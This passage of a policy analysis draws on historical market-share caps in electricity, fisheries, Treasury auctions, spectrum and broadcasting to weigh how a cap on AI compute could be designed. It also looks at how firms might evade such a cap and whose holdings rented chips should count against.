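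*Market Power in the England and Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000* (Sweeting 2007) found that generators still had considerable market power in the late 1990s, despite the new owners. Standard models of competition among a few firms predict that market power declines as concentration falls. These models assume that each firm bids to maximize its short-run profit, given its rivals' bids. Sweeting tested that assumption and found that from the beginning of 1997 the two largest generators could have made more money by producing more.

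The generators' restraint is hard to explain as ordinary withholding, which should stop once it is no longer profitable. It is consistent with tacit collusion, in which firms keep output low without any agreement because each expects that producing more would start a price war. The generators bid against one another every day, so any of them could quickly punish a rival that raised its output.

Another possible explanation is that National Power and PowerGen were trying to sell power stations and wanted high electricity prices to make the stations look valuable. Evans and Green mention this as a reason prices might have dropped when the sales ended in October 2000. It could also explain why the two firms gave up short-run profit. If so, the forced sales helped keep prices up for a time. A cloud company under orders to sell chips would have the same reason to keep rental prices high until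 it found a buyer.

### Why did prices fall?

By the start of 2003, wholesale prices were 40% lower than when the regulator had first suggested changing the trading system. But three things had changed at about the same time: ownership had become less concentrated, spare capacity had grown, and in March 2001 the government had replaced the Pool with the New Electricity Trading Arrangements (NETA), under which companies mostly traded directly with one another.

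Evans and Green tried to separate these causes using 78 months of data, from April 1996 to September 2002. For each month they calculated the Lerner index, the gap between price and marginal cost as a fraction of the price. They estimated how the index varied with concentration, with the ratio of demand to capacity, and with the change of rules. Their results depended on when they assumed the new rules had begun to have an effect.

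| Cause | Fall in price per MWh if NETA mattered from April 2001 | Fall in price per MWh if NETA mattered from October 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower concentration | £6.31 | £0.71 |
| More spare capacity | £1.36 | £1.08 |
| New trading rules | No significant effect | £4.00 |

These figures are for the Pool's basic energy price and its nearest equivalent under NETA. The margin between price and cost dropped suddenly in October 2000, six months before the rules changed. April seems the natural date for the new rules to take effect on prices, because generators cannot store electricity in March to sell in April. But if the generators had been colluding and expected NETA to make that impossible, they would have had less and less reason to keep prices high as April approached, because little time was left to punish a rival for undercutting them. In 2003 Evans and Green leaned towards this explanation,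 which fitted the data better and under which the plant sales contributed little to the drop.

Later work suggests that the plant sales lowered prices, rather than the new trading system, NETA. Green simulated competition among seven large generators and found that prices would have fallen even if the market's rules and the generators' behaviour had stayed the same. After he allowed for the simulated price, the energy price was about £2.60 per MWh higher under NETA. Evans and Green (2005), in a paper with the same title as their first, used a different model to simulate prices from April 1997 to March 2004. The relationship between simulated and actual prices did not change over that period, and they concluded that lower concentration had significantly reduced prices but the new trading system had not.

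That result is hard to reconcile with collusion that collapsed in 2000, which should have changed the relationship, so the generators' motives remain uncertain. Breaking up the two companies probably did lower prices eventually, but margins did not drop until more than four years after Eastern took over its leased plants in the summer of 1996. A legislature that capped compute could wait just as long for a benefit.

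Having more owners may not make firms act independently, at least for a while, which weakens the assumption that several capped AI firms would check one another. This applies most directly to prices and terms of service, where a few large firms can watch one another and respond every week. Firms that quietly avoid a price war might still resist a coup by one of them, because it would happen only once and they could lose everything if it succeeded.

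The British companies also exchanged one source of strength for another when they gave up power plants and gained millions of household customers. Academic work on electricity suggests that combining generation with retail supply tends to lower wholesale prices. A similar exchange in AI might worry a government more, because a firm could sell chips to comply with a cap and use the money to buy the software through which most people and companies use AI.

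### Italy's 50% limit

Italy came closer to a true share cap. In November 1998, the government decided to end the monopoly of Enel, the state electricity company. According to Eurofound's *Electricity supply liberalised*, from 1 January 2003 no company could produce or import more than 50% of the electricity used in Italy, and Enel had to sell at least 15,000 MW of capacity by that date.

Enel put the plants into three new companies: Eurogen (7,008 MW), Elettrogen (5,438 MW) and Interpower (2,611 MW), according to IJGlobal. A group led by the Spanish utility Endesa won Elettrogen with a €2.63 billion bid. A consortium bought Interpower, the last one sold, for €853 million including debt, according to Enel's *Interpower shares transferred to newco held by Energia Italiana, Electrabel, Acea* (2003). Enel received about €8.3 billion for all three, or roughly €550,000 per megawatt.

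The sale shows that a government can make a dominant company give up a lot of working equipment in about four years, and that buyers will pay for it. Chips might be easier to move than power plants, but four years is most of a chip's useful life, so a compute cap with that deadline would let a firm comply by selling obsolete chips.

Italy capped each company's share of electricity supply rather than its share of power plants. Such a cap is poorly suited to preventing withholding, because a company with 60% of the plants could get below 50% of supply by running them less, which is also how it would raise the price. A cap on the computing that firms use would have the same weakness, since a firm could comply by leaving chips idle while keeping them ready for an emergency. A cap on installed chips would count idle chips too.

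More than two decades after the sales, the Italian government still thought it needed a rule on bidding as well as a limit on size. The 2026 Energy Bills Decree gave the energy regulator three months to introduce new criteria to prevent economic withholding in the day-ahead market, according to *Conversion into law of the so called Energy Bills Decree*. That doesn't prove that any company was withholding.

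### Texas's 20% limit

Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Limitation of Ownership of Installed Capacity* (2026), a power generation company may not "own and control" more than 20% of the generating capacity located in a power region or able to deliver electricity to it. The total includes plants outside the region that can serve customers inside it. A compute cap written this way would count foreign data centres that could serve American users.

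The Texas Utilities Code also requires the state's utility commission to count the capacity of certain related entities toward a company's total. The commission may waive or modify the limit for good cause where a power region extends beyond Texas. If a company is affiliated with a utility that had more than 27% of a region's capacity at the start of 1999, its total excludes some older plants in areas with ozone pollution, provided their owner has committed to comply with another section of the code. This exclusion makes it easier for the companies most likely to exceed the limit to stay within it.

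The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted rules in 2000 that require a company with more than 20% of generating capacity to file a plan to reduce its market power. Owners of power plants must also report their capacity, so the commission does not have to estimate it, whereas Epoch AI estimates chip capacity from revenue and press reports.

The phrase "own and control" may narrow the limit. Amazon, for example, owns chips that Anthropic controls for the length of a contract. If a law counted only chips that a firm both owned and controlled, those chips might not count against either company. A 2007 bill in the Texas Legislature would have covered capacity that a company owned, controlled, or both. Texas bills in 2021 and 2023 would have raised the limit to 25%. The 2026 code still has the original wording and 20% limit.

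The limit's effect on prices is hard to determine. The limit began when Texas started letting customers choose their electricity supplier, so comparing prices before and after would mix the effects of the two changes.

### Selling the output and keeping the plant

Regulators can also make a company sell temporary use of its plants while it keeps ownership. *Virtual power plant auctions* (Ausubel and Cramton, 2010) describes how this began in France. In 2001, Électricité de France (EDF) wanted joint control of EnBW, Germany's fourth-largest utility, which might otherwise have competed with it in France. The European Commission allowed the deal on condition that EDF auction rights to 6 GW of its French capacity. EDF kept its nuclear plants because it had a good safety record and ran them more cheaply as a group.

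The winning bidder pays a monthly fee for each megawatt and can take electricity at a fixed price close to the plant's running cost. In December 2009 that price was €10 per MWh for base-load contracts, which buyers use almost all the time, and €53 for peak-load contracts, which they use when electricity is expensive. If the market price is €40 per MWh, the holder of a base-load contract takes the power and gains €30 per MWh. EDF can't profit from a higher market price on that part of its output, because the gain goes to the buyer.

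EDF held an auction every three months and offered contracts lasting from three months to four years. The auctioneer raised the price in rounds, and bidders said how much they wanted at each price, until demand no longer exceeded supply. Demand in the first round was typically about four times the amount on offer. Short contracts and frequent auctions let a newcomer buy more as it won customers.

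The auctions helped newcomers more than they reduced EDF's dominance. In 2001 France had almost no wholesale electricity market, and eight years later observers generally considered its market the third most active in Europe. But EDF had over 80% of the French electricity market and never auctioned more than 10% of the country's generating capacity. In the earlier example, the company with 10 GW would still gain from withholding 2 GW if it had sold the rights to 1 GW. It would have to sell the rights to 7 GW before withholding was no longer profitable.

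Ausubel and Cramton doubt that such auctions could grow enough to change this, because only competitors want the contracts and many auctions outside France had already struggled to get bids above the minimum price. The economist Christian Schultz would prefer long contracts sold all at once, which would be closer to selling the plants. EDF seems to have found the arrangement tolerable. It kept auctioning contracts after its ten-year obligation ended, according to *An open-access obligation is the best way to enhance competition*, which recommends a similar remedy for mobile networks.

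### What would this look like for compute?

A cloud company over its cap could keep its data centres and auction the right to use some of its chips. In such a virtual sale, Google might offer periods of, say, three months to three years on the 1 million H100e that would have put it over a 20% ownership cap at the end of 2025. Winners would pay the auction price, plus an hourly charge covering only electricity and maintenance. A higher hourly charge would discourage them from using the chips, as Eastern's £6 fee did with its power plants.

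Cloud companies now choose their customers and negotiate the terms. An auction would take both decisions away from them. Texas also uses capacity auctions. Section 39.153 of the Texas Utilities Code lets a utility auction extra capacity to comply with the 20% limit, and it bars the utility's affiliates from buying its capacity. The same bar in AI would keep a cloud company from passing its chips to a lab it partly owned.

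AI capacity would be harder to define for an auction than electricity. One megawatt-hour is much like another once it is on the grid, but a large training run needs thousands of fast chips with fast connections between them. An auction of scattered older chips might help a firm that runs small models but be useless to a frontier lab. The auctioneer would have to specify the type of chip, the size of each cluster and probably its location.

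Contract length would matter more for AI chips than it did for EDF's power plants. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so even a four-year contract transfers only a small part of its output. If a chip is useful for about five years, a four-year contract transfers most of its value and is close to an outright sale.

The owner would still have physical control, however long the contract. EDF's buyers could get electricity from other plants on the grid, but a lab whose model runs in Google's building depends on Google to keep the machines on. In a crisis, Google could break its contracts and take the chips back. Virtual sales could therefore improve competition while doing little to stop the owner of the data centres from seizing power. They would also let the owner cut off a dangerous tenant, which it could not do after a physical sale.

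### Limits on fishing quota

Many fisheries use tradable quotas. The regulator sets the total catch for each year, and quota holders own percentages of that total. If the total is 20 million pounds, a holder with 1% may catch 200,000 pounds or sell the quota. Quota tends to move to whoever can fish most profitably. Ho found that trading lowered fishers' production costs after Norway made its fishing permits tradable in the 2000s.

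Lower fishing costs can come with fewer boats and fewer ports with work, so regulators often restrict who may buy quota or how much one holder may own. A limit on holdings is a share cap in the strict sense, and it is easy to calculate because the regulator sets the total quota and records every transfer. Aspelund (2025) notes that restrictions on trade can help workers by increasing employment or preventing the concentration of earnings, which matters most where workers could not earn as much elsewhere.

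The best measurement of what such restrictions cost comes from Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries. Boats there used to race to catch what they could before the season closed, and some halibut seasons lasted only 24 hours. Tradable quotas replaced the race in 1995 and came with several rules to protect small operators. In *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015) measured the cost of two of these rules.

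One rule divides quota into classes. Anyone, including a company, may own Class A quota, lease it out and use it on a boat of any size. The owner of any other class must generally be an individual who is on board, and the boat must be a certain length. The other rule groups some quota into blocks that owners cannot divide, and limits how many blocks one person may hold.

The price of quota reflects the profit that buyers expect from fishing it in future years. If unrestricted quota sells for $20 a pound and restricted quota for $17, the restriction costs about $3 a pound. Kroetz and colleagues made this comparison with data on 4,870 halibut and 2,160 sablefish quota sales. Their main results cover 2000 to 2011. They adjusted for the fishing area in each year and for the season, and gave more weight to large sales. They multiplied each price gap by the amount of restricted quota.

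| Restriction | Loss in value, halibut | Loss in value, sablefish |
|---|---|---|
| Class rules | $73 million | $36 million |
| Block rules | $28 million | $8 million |
| Both together | $117 million (25%) | $39 million (9%) |

The effects of the rules overlap, so the first two rows do not add up to the third. The losses are in 2012 dollars and cover all future years. For halibut, the total loss was a little over half of what the fleet earned from its catch in 2011. The estimated loss ranged from roughly 10% to 35% of the value of the fisheries across different versions of the analysis.

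None of these figures measures the cost of a share cap. The Alaskan programme also limits how much quota one holder may accumulate, but Kroetz and colleagues left those limits out because there was evidence that fishers had found ways around them. The block rules are the closest to a share cap because they restrict the size of a holding. They cost about 6% of the halibut fishery's unrestricted value and 2% of the sablefish fishery's. Part of that loss comes from making quota indivisible, which a compute cap would not have to do. An earlier report by Kroetz and Sanchirico discusses the potential costs of accumulation limits in a trawl fishery but does not put a value on the social benefits.

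Rules on how owners could use their quota cost the most. Class A halibut quota without a block restriction sold for $2.63 a pound more than the equivalent Class B quota, although owners fished both with the same lengths and types of boat. The difference probably reflects Class A owners' freedom to lease their quota, own it through a company and stay ashore. Class A accounted for only about 1% of halibut sales with a recorded price, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the price difference suggests that a compute cap would cost much more if it also stopped firms from renting chips to one another.

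The method assumes that unrestricted quota would keep its price if all quota became unrestricted. It also counts only the value lost to quota owners, not any gain to crews and ports. Resources' *The Costs of Competing Goals in Fishery Management* adds that restrictions can win over people who would otherwise oppose a quota system, so that it starts sooner. There are other ways to help those who lose out. Peru set up a fund to pay for early retirement and retraining when it introduced quotas for its anchoveta fishery.

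### How the cases compare

| Case | What regulators limited | Evidence on cost | Evidence on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Two companies' plants, through negotiated sales | No estimate of lost efficiency | High margins for years, then a sharp fall |
| Italy | Share of electricity produced or imported, at 50% | Enel received €8.3 billion; no estimate of lost efficiency | Withholding still a concern in 2026 |
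| Texas | Share of installed capacity, at 20% | No estimate | Hard to separate from the opening of the retail market |
| EDF | Use of up to 10% of French capacity, through auctions | No estimate; EDF later continued voluntarily | More entry, but little change in concentration |
| Alaska | Use of quota and size of holdings | 25% of value for halibut and 9% for sablefish, from class and block rules only | Not measured |

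The electricity cases provide more evidence on conduct and the fisheries more on cost, and neither makes up well for what the other lacks. In a fishery the total catch is fixed, so when one holder reaches its limit, somebody else catches the fish, perhaps at a higher cost. No rule fixes the number of AI chips. If a capped firm cancels an order and no rival can afford to take it over, the chips may never be made, and an estimate based on the Alaskan method would miss that loss. While manufacturers are selling every chip they can make, rivals would probably buy what the capped firm could not.

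The economic loss also depends on what the next owner may do with the asset. Enel's buyers got whole power plants and could run them as they liked, so Italy lost output only if they ran the plants worse than Enel had. In Alaska, the rules still applied after quota was sold, which reduced its value to everyone who might buy it. A cap that made a firm sell chips without restricting how the buyer used them would be closer to the Italian case, and would probably cause a smaller loss than one that reserved the chips for small companies or particular kinds of work.

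## How do firms get round a cap?

Companies have escaped limits on their holdings by bidding in customers' names, working through partners that only looked independent, controlling assets by contract, and moving to markets that had no limit. Regulators punished some of them, but one case from a 2014 auction was still in court in 2022, and in another the limit didn't apply in the market the company moved to. Most of the disputes were about whose holdings count towards whose limit. A cap on AI capacity would raise many such disputes, because the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it.

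### Bidding in customers' names

The US Treasury borrows by auctioning notes and bonds, mostly to dealers who resell them. A dealer that got hold of nearly a whole issue could overcharge traders who had already promised to deliver those notes. In the early 1990s the Treasury therefore limited each bidder's bids at any one yield (the rate of return a bidder asks for) to 35% of the amount on offer.

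On 21 February 1991 the US Treasury auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC, the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers bid for $3.15 billion in its own name, exactly 35% of the issue. It then made two more bids of the same size and yield in the names of two customers, Quantum Fund and Mercury Asset Management, without their knowledge. The three bids came to $9.45 billion, more than the whole issue.

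Officials noticed something odd that day partly by luck. According to a Treasury chronology kept by the SEC Historical Society (1991), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported two bids from firms that seemed to be related. One was Salomon's bid in the name of Warburg Asset Management, apparently the Mercury bid under another name, and the other was from S.G. Warburg, a dealer bidding for itself. The two bids would not have stood out if Salomon had used a customer with no related firm in the auction.

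In May, Salomon got past the limit through real customers who were buying. The Los Angeles Times' *Cornering the Market* (1991) summarises what the firm later told Congress. Salomon bid $4.2 billion for itself, $4.287 billion for Quantum and $2 billion for another fund, Tiger Investments. It then financed both funds' purchases, which took its indirect stake to 94% of the issue. Checking that the customers existed would not have revealed the loans linking them to Salomon. An AI firm at its cap could similarly lend a friendly data centre company the money to buy chips, then rent the chips from it.

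According to the SEC, Salomon made ten false bids worth $15.5 billion between August 1989 and May 1991, and obtained $9.5 billion of securities through them in breach of the rules. The firm settled with the Justice Department and the SEC for $290 million. American Banker reported that $122 million of this was civil fines, $68 million settled the Justice Department's claims and $100 million went into a fund for investors who had lost money. Salomon also accepted a 60-day suspension as a primary dealer, but did not admit wrongdoing.

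Salomon Brothers' senior managers paid much less than the firm did. American Banker reported that John Gutfreund, the chairman, agreed to pay $100,000 and Thomas Strauss, the president, $75,000 for failing to investigate promptly after the firm's lawyer told them about false bids in April 1991. The SEC separately sued the two traders it held responsible for the bids. The false bidding had gone on for nearly two years, even though the government ran every auction and knew the name on every bid. A regulator of AI chips would start with less information, since most chip sales are private.

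### Partners that only looked independent

In the auction of AWS-3 mobile spectrum that began in 2014, the FCC gave discounts, called bidding credits, to "very small businesses" with annual revenue below $15 million. Northstar Wireless, a new company, won licences worth $7 billion and claimed almost $2 billion in credits. According to a Supreme Court brief by the Justice Department, Dish owned 85% of Northstar and had annual revenue of $13 billion. SNR Wireless, which Dish also backed, claimed $1.4 billion in credits.

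To award bidding credits, the FCC had to decide whether a company was small or part of a large one, as a regulator enforcing a cap would. The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, explained that the FCC's rule attributes to a bidder the revenue of any company that controls it, whether by law or in practice. A company can have control without a majority shareholding. Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the FCC judges control in practice by six factors: who has full use of the equipment, who runs daily operations, who sets policy, who hires and fires staff, who pays the bills and who receives the profits.

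The FCC decided that Dish controlled both companies and refused them the credits. Northstar and SNR then said they couldn't afford all the licences they had won. They paid full price for some and defaulted on 197 others, by the count in Wireless Estimator's *D.C. Circuit will not reverse FCC's ruling*. The FCC fined them hundreds of millions of dollars for the defaults.

In 2017 the D.C. Circuit agreed that Dish controlled the two companies, citing its contractual rights to manage them. But the court also found that the FCC had not given the companies proper notice, according to Next TV's *Court Won't Reverse FCC Call That Dish Controlled AWS-3 Bidders*, so it sent the case back to the agency. The companies rewrote their agreements with Dish in nearly identical ways. The FCC again refused the credits, and the court upheld that decision in 2022.

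Dish's partners kept a lot of spectrum. According to RCR Wireless' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms*, they did not have to find another $3.3 billion, because they returned some licences and used the money saved to pay full price for the rest. They faced a further liability if the returned licences sold for less in a new auction. If they had agreed to pay $100 million for a licence and it then sold for $70 million, they might owe the $30 million difference. Such a liability discourages bidders from taking more than they can legally keep, and a compute cap could include a similar one for firms that have to give up chips.

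Deciding who controls a company takes judgment, and the FCC had not always been strict. Its staff had granted credits to some small businesses despite what the court called "extensive supervision" by established investors, so large companies could not be sure in advance how much control was too much. The dispute also lasted longer than the useful life of an AI chip, so a compute regulator would need the power to stop disputed chips from being used until the final ruling.

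### Control by contract

American broadcasting shows how a company can run an asset without owning it. The FCC's national ownership rule bars a company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of US households. Nexstar, the largest station owner, had reached the limit by 2024. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) describes how Nexstar worked with Mission Broadcasting, a much smaller company owned by two individuals.

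Mission held the licences for 29 full-power stations in 26 markets, and Nexstar operated all of them, alone or jointly. Nexstar also guaranteed Mission's bank debt and had options to buy each station. When Mission applied to buy a station in Detroit, the two companies planned a similar arrangement. Nexstar would sell all the station's advertising and keep 30% of the revenue, receive another $155,500 a month for services, and negotiate fees with cable companies. It could later buy the station at a price set by a formula.

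Under accounting rules, Nexstar had a controlling financial interest in Mission, so it included Mission's revenue and assets in the accounts it published for investors. But it left Mission out when it calculated its reach for the FCC. A compute regulator could look for the same mismatch by comparing a firm's declared chips with its published accounts.

The 39% limit also undercounted the reach of some stations that Nexstar did own. The FCC counts only half the households in a market if the station broadcasts in the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, a discount that dates from when UHF signals reached fewer homes. A company with only UHF stations could operate in markets with 78% of the country's households and still comply. In 2024 Nexstar's official reach was 39.2%, which was legal because population growth had pushed it over the limit. Its website put its reach at more than 68%, including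 partner stations.

A cap on compute could go wrong in the same way. Suppose lawmakers counted at half their rated speed any chips used to recommend videos, because those chips do no frontier work. If a firm later moved them to a frontier model, it could use twice the allowed capacity unless the discount ended at once.

In March 2024, the FCC proposed its first fine for breaching the national limit (Communications Daily, 2024). The case concerned WPIX, a New York station that Nexstar acquired when it bought Tribune Media. Nexstar sold the station to the broadcaster Scripps for $75 million in 2019 as part of the divestitures for that deal. According to NewscastStudio's *FCC rules Nexstar-WPIX deal violates ownership rules* (2024), Nexstar kept an option to buy the station back and transferred it to Mission, which bought WPIX in 2020. Nexstar then ran the station in return for all of its revenue.

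The FCC provisionally concluded that Nexstar controlled WPIX and had therefore exceeded the 39% limit. It proposed fines of $1.2 million for Nexstar and $612,395 for Mission, and required a sale to bring Nexstar back within the limit. Nexstar's revenue was about $5 billion a year, so its fine equalled roughly two hours of revenue. The company disputed the findings and argued that the FCC had approved its agreements with Mission in 2020, according to TV Tech's *Nexstar Disputes FCC $1.2M Fine, Order to Sell WPIX*.

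By March 2026 Nexstar no longer needed partners to grow, because the FCC's Media Bureau waived the limit so that it could buy Tegna, another large station owner. The combined company's reach is 54.5% after the UHF discount, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), and over 80% without it, according to a statement on the FCC's website. On 6 August the FCC voted to repeal the limit and review large deals case by case. The repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027 (Federal Register, 2026), so the limit is still formally in force.

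Courts could still change both outcomes. In late November, unions and campaign groups asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to suspend the repeal while they challenge it (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). In a separate antitrust case brought by 13 states and the pay-TV company DirecTV, a judge has issued a preliminary injunction against the merger. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments about that injunction on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The trial is due in July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

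In August, a judge ruled that Nexstar had violated the preliminary injunction on its merger with Tegna through appointments to Tegna's board (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). An order to keep two companies separate has to cover who sits on their boards as well as who owns their assets. If a regulator let an AI firm keep a stake in a rival on condition that it stayed out of the rival's decisions, that condition would also have to cover board seats.

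### Moving to a market without a limit

Jensen compared his suggested ceiling on compute to position limits on natural gas futures, which are contracts to buy or sell gas at an agreed price in a given month. A position limit restricts how many of these contracts one trader may hold. It usually applies to the net position, so a trader with 12,000 contracts to buy and 9,000 to sell in the same month has a position of 3,000. Exchanges and regulators use these limits to stop one trader from becoming large enough to move the price or leave others unable to get out of their contracts.

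Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund, dominated the US gas market in 2006, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Markets*. On 8 August the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) told it to reduce its holdings for September. Amaranth complied, but increased its holdings on another exchange, ICE, which had no limits and was outside the authority of the federal futures regulator. The switch cost almost nothing, because contracts on the two exchanges followed the same gas price.

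Suppose a trader holds 40,000 natural gas contracts on NYMEX and the exchange orders it to cut them to 25,000. If the trader then buys the equivalent of 15,000 on ICE, another exchange, its bet on the price of gas is as large as before. NYMEX sees only that the trader's position there has fallen by more than a third, and may conclude that the danger has passed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coleman Report* criticizes this gap, saying that NYMEX had to make important decisions without knowing what the hedge fund Amaranth held elsewhere. The senators wanted Congress to put both markets under the federal regulator.

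Amaranth got round its limit without a false name or a secret partner. An AI firm at a national cap could do something similar by renting chips abroad, since a model in another country can serve American customers or do research for an American lab. Building a data centre takes much longer than buying a gas contract, but renting an existing one can be quick. A national cap would therefore have to count a firm's foreign chips too, as the Texas limit counts power plants outside the region that can deliver electricity to it. The regulator would also need figures from abroad, or, like NYMEX, it would see only part of what the firm held.

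Firms could also get round a cap in their home market. If the cap covered only chips above a certain speed, they could buy large numbers of slightly slower ones. A cap measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) that covers every AI chip, however slow, would make this harder.

### Whose holdings should count?

The simplest attribution rule assigns an asset to whoever is named on the bid or the title deed. Neither the Treasury nor the FCC found that sufficient. An ownership threshold goes further by attributing a company's assets to any shareholder who owns more than a set percentage of it. Firms and regulators can both check such a rule, but investors can plan around it. If the threshold is 20%, a cloud company can buy 19% of each of ten smaller firms, and none of their chips will count toward its cap.

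A high ownership threshold leaves firms more room to get round a cap than a low one. A 50% test, like the one US export regulators have written for affiliates of blacklisted companies, would have covered Northstar but not Mission, in which Nexstar owned no majority stake. A very low threshold would also cover pension funds and other investors with no say in how a company uses its chips. The FCC dealt with this problem in 1999, when it relaxed its 45 MHz spectrum cap for passive institutional investors.

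Loans can give as much influence as shares. The FCC's equity-debt-plus rule for broadcasting accounts for this, as Lerman Senter's *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture* explains. A station counts as an investor's if the investor's shares and loans together exceed 33% of the licensee's total assets and the investor also either supplies the station's programmes or has another station in the same market. The FCC applied the rule to WPIX because Nexstar had guaranteed Mission's senior debt.

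Suppose a data centre company has $10 billion of assets, financed by $2 billion of shares and $8 billion of debt. A cloud company buys 15% of the shares for $0.3 billion and lends another $3.5 billion. The cloud company is below a 20% ownership threshold, but it has financed 38% of the assets. If it also supplies the chips or rents the finished data centre, a rule like the FCC's would count the chips as the cloud company's own. The rule would also have caught an arrangement like Salomon's loans to its customers in May 1991, where the lender had an obvious commercial link to the buyer.

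US futures regulation applies one limit to all the accounts that a trader controls or has more than a small stake in, with exemptions for companies that trade independently of their owners. Traders who agree to act together also share one limit. A similar rule could cover AI labs that coordinate their purchases without owning any part of each other, though a regulator would need some evidence of the agreement.

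Emissions auctions group related bidders in advance. Under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a programme of north-eastern US states, and under California's programme, companies must have an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The states auction allowances and limit how much one bidder may buy at each auction. Affiliated bidders share a single limit, so a power company can't buy more by bidding through five subsidiaries. Companies disclose how they are related before the auction, so officials don't have to spot the links on the day, as they did with Salomon.

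These limits appear to have held, in that neither programme has had a well-known scandal like Salomon's, but this is fairly weak evidence. A bidder has less to gain from cheating if it can buy more allowances from other companies after the auction, and successful cheating would not be public. Because allowances can be resold, an auction limit also doesn't cap how many a company ends up with. California has a separate limit on holdings for that reason, whereas RGGI relies on monitoring the market. A compute cap that applied only to new purchases from Nvidia would have the same gap, because firms could buy or rent used chips from one another.

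### AI contracts that would test the rule

A law could attribute each chip to its owner, to the firm that uses it or to the firm that controls it. This choice changes who the chip is attributed to in several arrangements that are already common or would be easy to set up.

| Arrangement | By ownership | By use | By control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab rents a whole data centre for years | Landlord | Lab | Probably the lab |
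| A cloud company rents chips from a smaller provider and rents them out again | Smaller provider | Final customer | Whoever can reassign the chips |
| A joint venture owns a data centre that one firm fills | Joint venture | Firm that fills it | Probably that firm |
| A cloud company runs a lab's model for its own customers | Cloud company | Cloud company or its customers | Cloud company |
| A firm spins off its data centres and rents them all back | Spin-off | Original firm | Original firm |

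Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and passes them on to its customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Technology companies often share ownership of data centres with outside investors through joint ventures, as Meta will with its future Hyperion site. Neither arrangement is necessarily an attempt at evasion. Epoch AI attributes such chips to the technology company informally, without strict legal criteria. A statute would need strict criteria, and firms could then choose the structure that counted least towards the cap.

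Spin-offs would be the most tempting way to comply with a cap on ownership. A firm with 30% of the country's chips could put half of them into a new company, give its own shareholders the new company's shares, and keep 15%. If a founder held most of the votes in both, a control test would treat them as one firm. If thousands of investors held the shares, the new company might become independent, but if it rented all its chips to its former parent for ten years, the same managers would still be using them for the same work. Eastern Electricity, by contrast, ran the British power plants it leased. The regulator would have to limit rental contracts between the two companies as part of the split.

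Exclusive supply contracts are harder to catch, because they cover chips that nobody has yet. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and manufacturers will add 40 million next year. A firm with 2 million has 10% of the stock. If it signs contracts for half of the new chips, it will have 22 million out of 60 million, or 37%. It would not breach a 20% cap on holdings until the chips were delivered, and by then its rivals would have spent a year unable to order them. A cap could count firm orders as well as chips in use, measured against the total of both. The regulator would then have to decide how to treat options, such as Nexstar's right to buy Mission's stations. An option costs little and doesn't oblige its holder to buy, but it can stop anyone else from buying.

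Licensing a model to other hosts raises a different problem, which is whether the hosts' chips should count toward the lab's cap. Epoch AI notes that when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers, OpenAI shares in the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. A test based on control would exclude those chips from OpenAI's total, while one based on revenue would include at least some of them. Control seems the better test if lawmakers fear that a lab will suddenly redirect its capacity, since OpenAI can't redirect Microsoft's chips. It is a worse test if they fear a hidden loyalty inside the model, which would be present wherever the model runs. Counting every chip that runs a lab's model would cover that danger, but a lab that published its model could then exceed its cap because other people ran it on their own computers.

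### Whose cap would Anthropic's chips count against?

Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that around 500,000 of these came from Amazon's Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana. Anthropic rented most of the rest from Amazon and Google at other sites. In 2026 it also rented Colossus 1, which has roughly 300,000 H100e, from SpaceX.

The figures here rest on two simplifying assumptions, that Amazon and Google each supplied half of the chips outside Rainier and that no one else's capacity grew during 2026. Anthropic then uses 850,000 of Amazon's H100e, 350,000 of Google's and 300,000 of SpaceX's, a total of 1.5 million. The table gives each firm's share of 20 million H100e under three attribution rules. It treats Amazon, Google and SpaceX as the users of all their other chips, which overstates their use because cloud companies have many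 other customers.

| Firm | Count against owner | Count against user | Count against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 23.25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 12.5% | 8.25% | 12.5% |
| SpaceX | 3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Total | 40.5% | 40.5% | 48% |

Under a 10% cap, Amazon would exceed the limit if the law counted chips against their owner, but not if it counted them against their user. Amazon could therefore comply with a cap on use by renting out more chips, while still owning an eighth of the world's total. A cap on ownership would not restrict Anthropic at all. Counting each chip against both its owner and its user closes both gaps, because neither firm can reduce its own total by signing a lease.

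Counting each rented chip as half the owner's and half the customer's would be a weaker rule. If a firm rented out all its chips, only half of them would count as its own, so under a 20% cap it could own 40% of the total.

Counting rented chips toward both the owner's and the renter's share makes any given percentage cap stricter. If firms rent out a fraction *r* of all chips, the shares add up to 1 + *r* instead of 1, and a cap of *s* requires at least (1 + *r*)/*s* firms to hold and use everything. Without double counting, a 20% cap requires at least five firms. With it, the cap would require eight if firms rented out half of all chips. To keep the minimum at five, legislators could raise the cap to 30% or divide each firm's count by the double-counted total. With the second method, every new lease would slightly change every firm's share.

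Chains of leases would inflate the total further. If a small provider rents chips to Microsoft, which rents them to a lab, a rule that counted every firm in the chain would count each chip three times. The law could leave out a firm in the middle that couldn't choose how the chips were used, though Microsoft probably could choose whenever a customer's contract ended.

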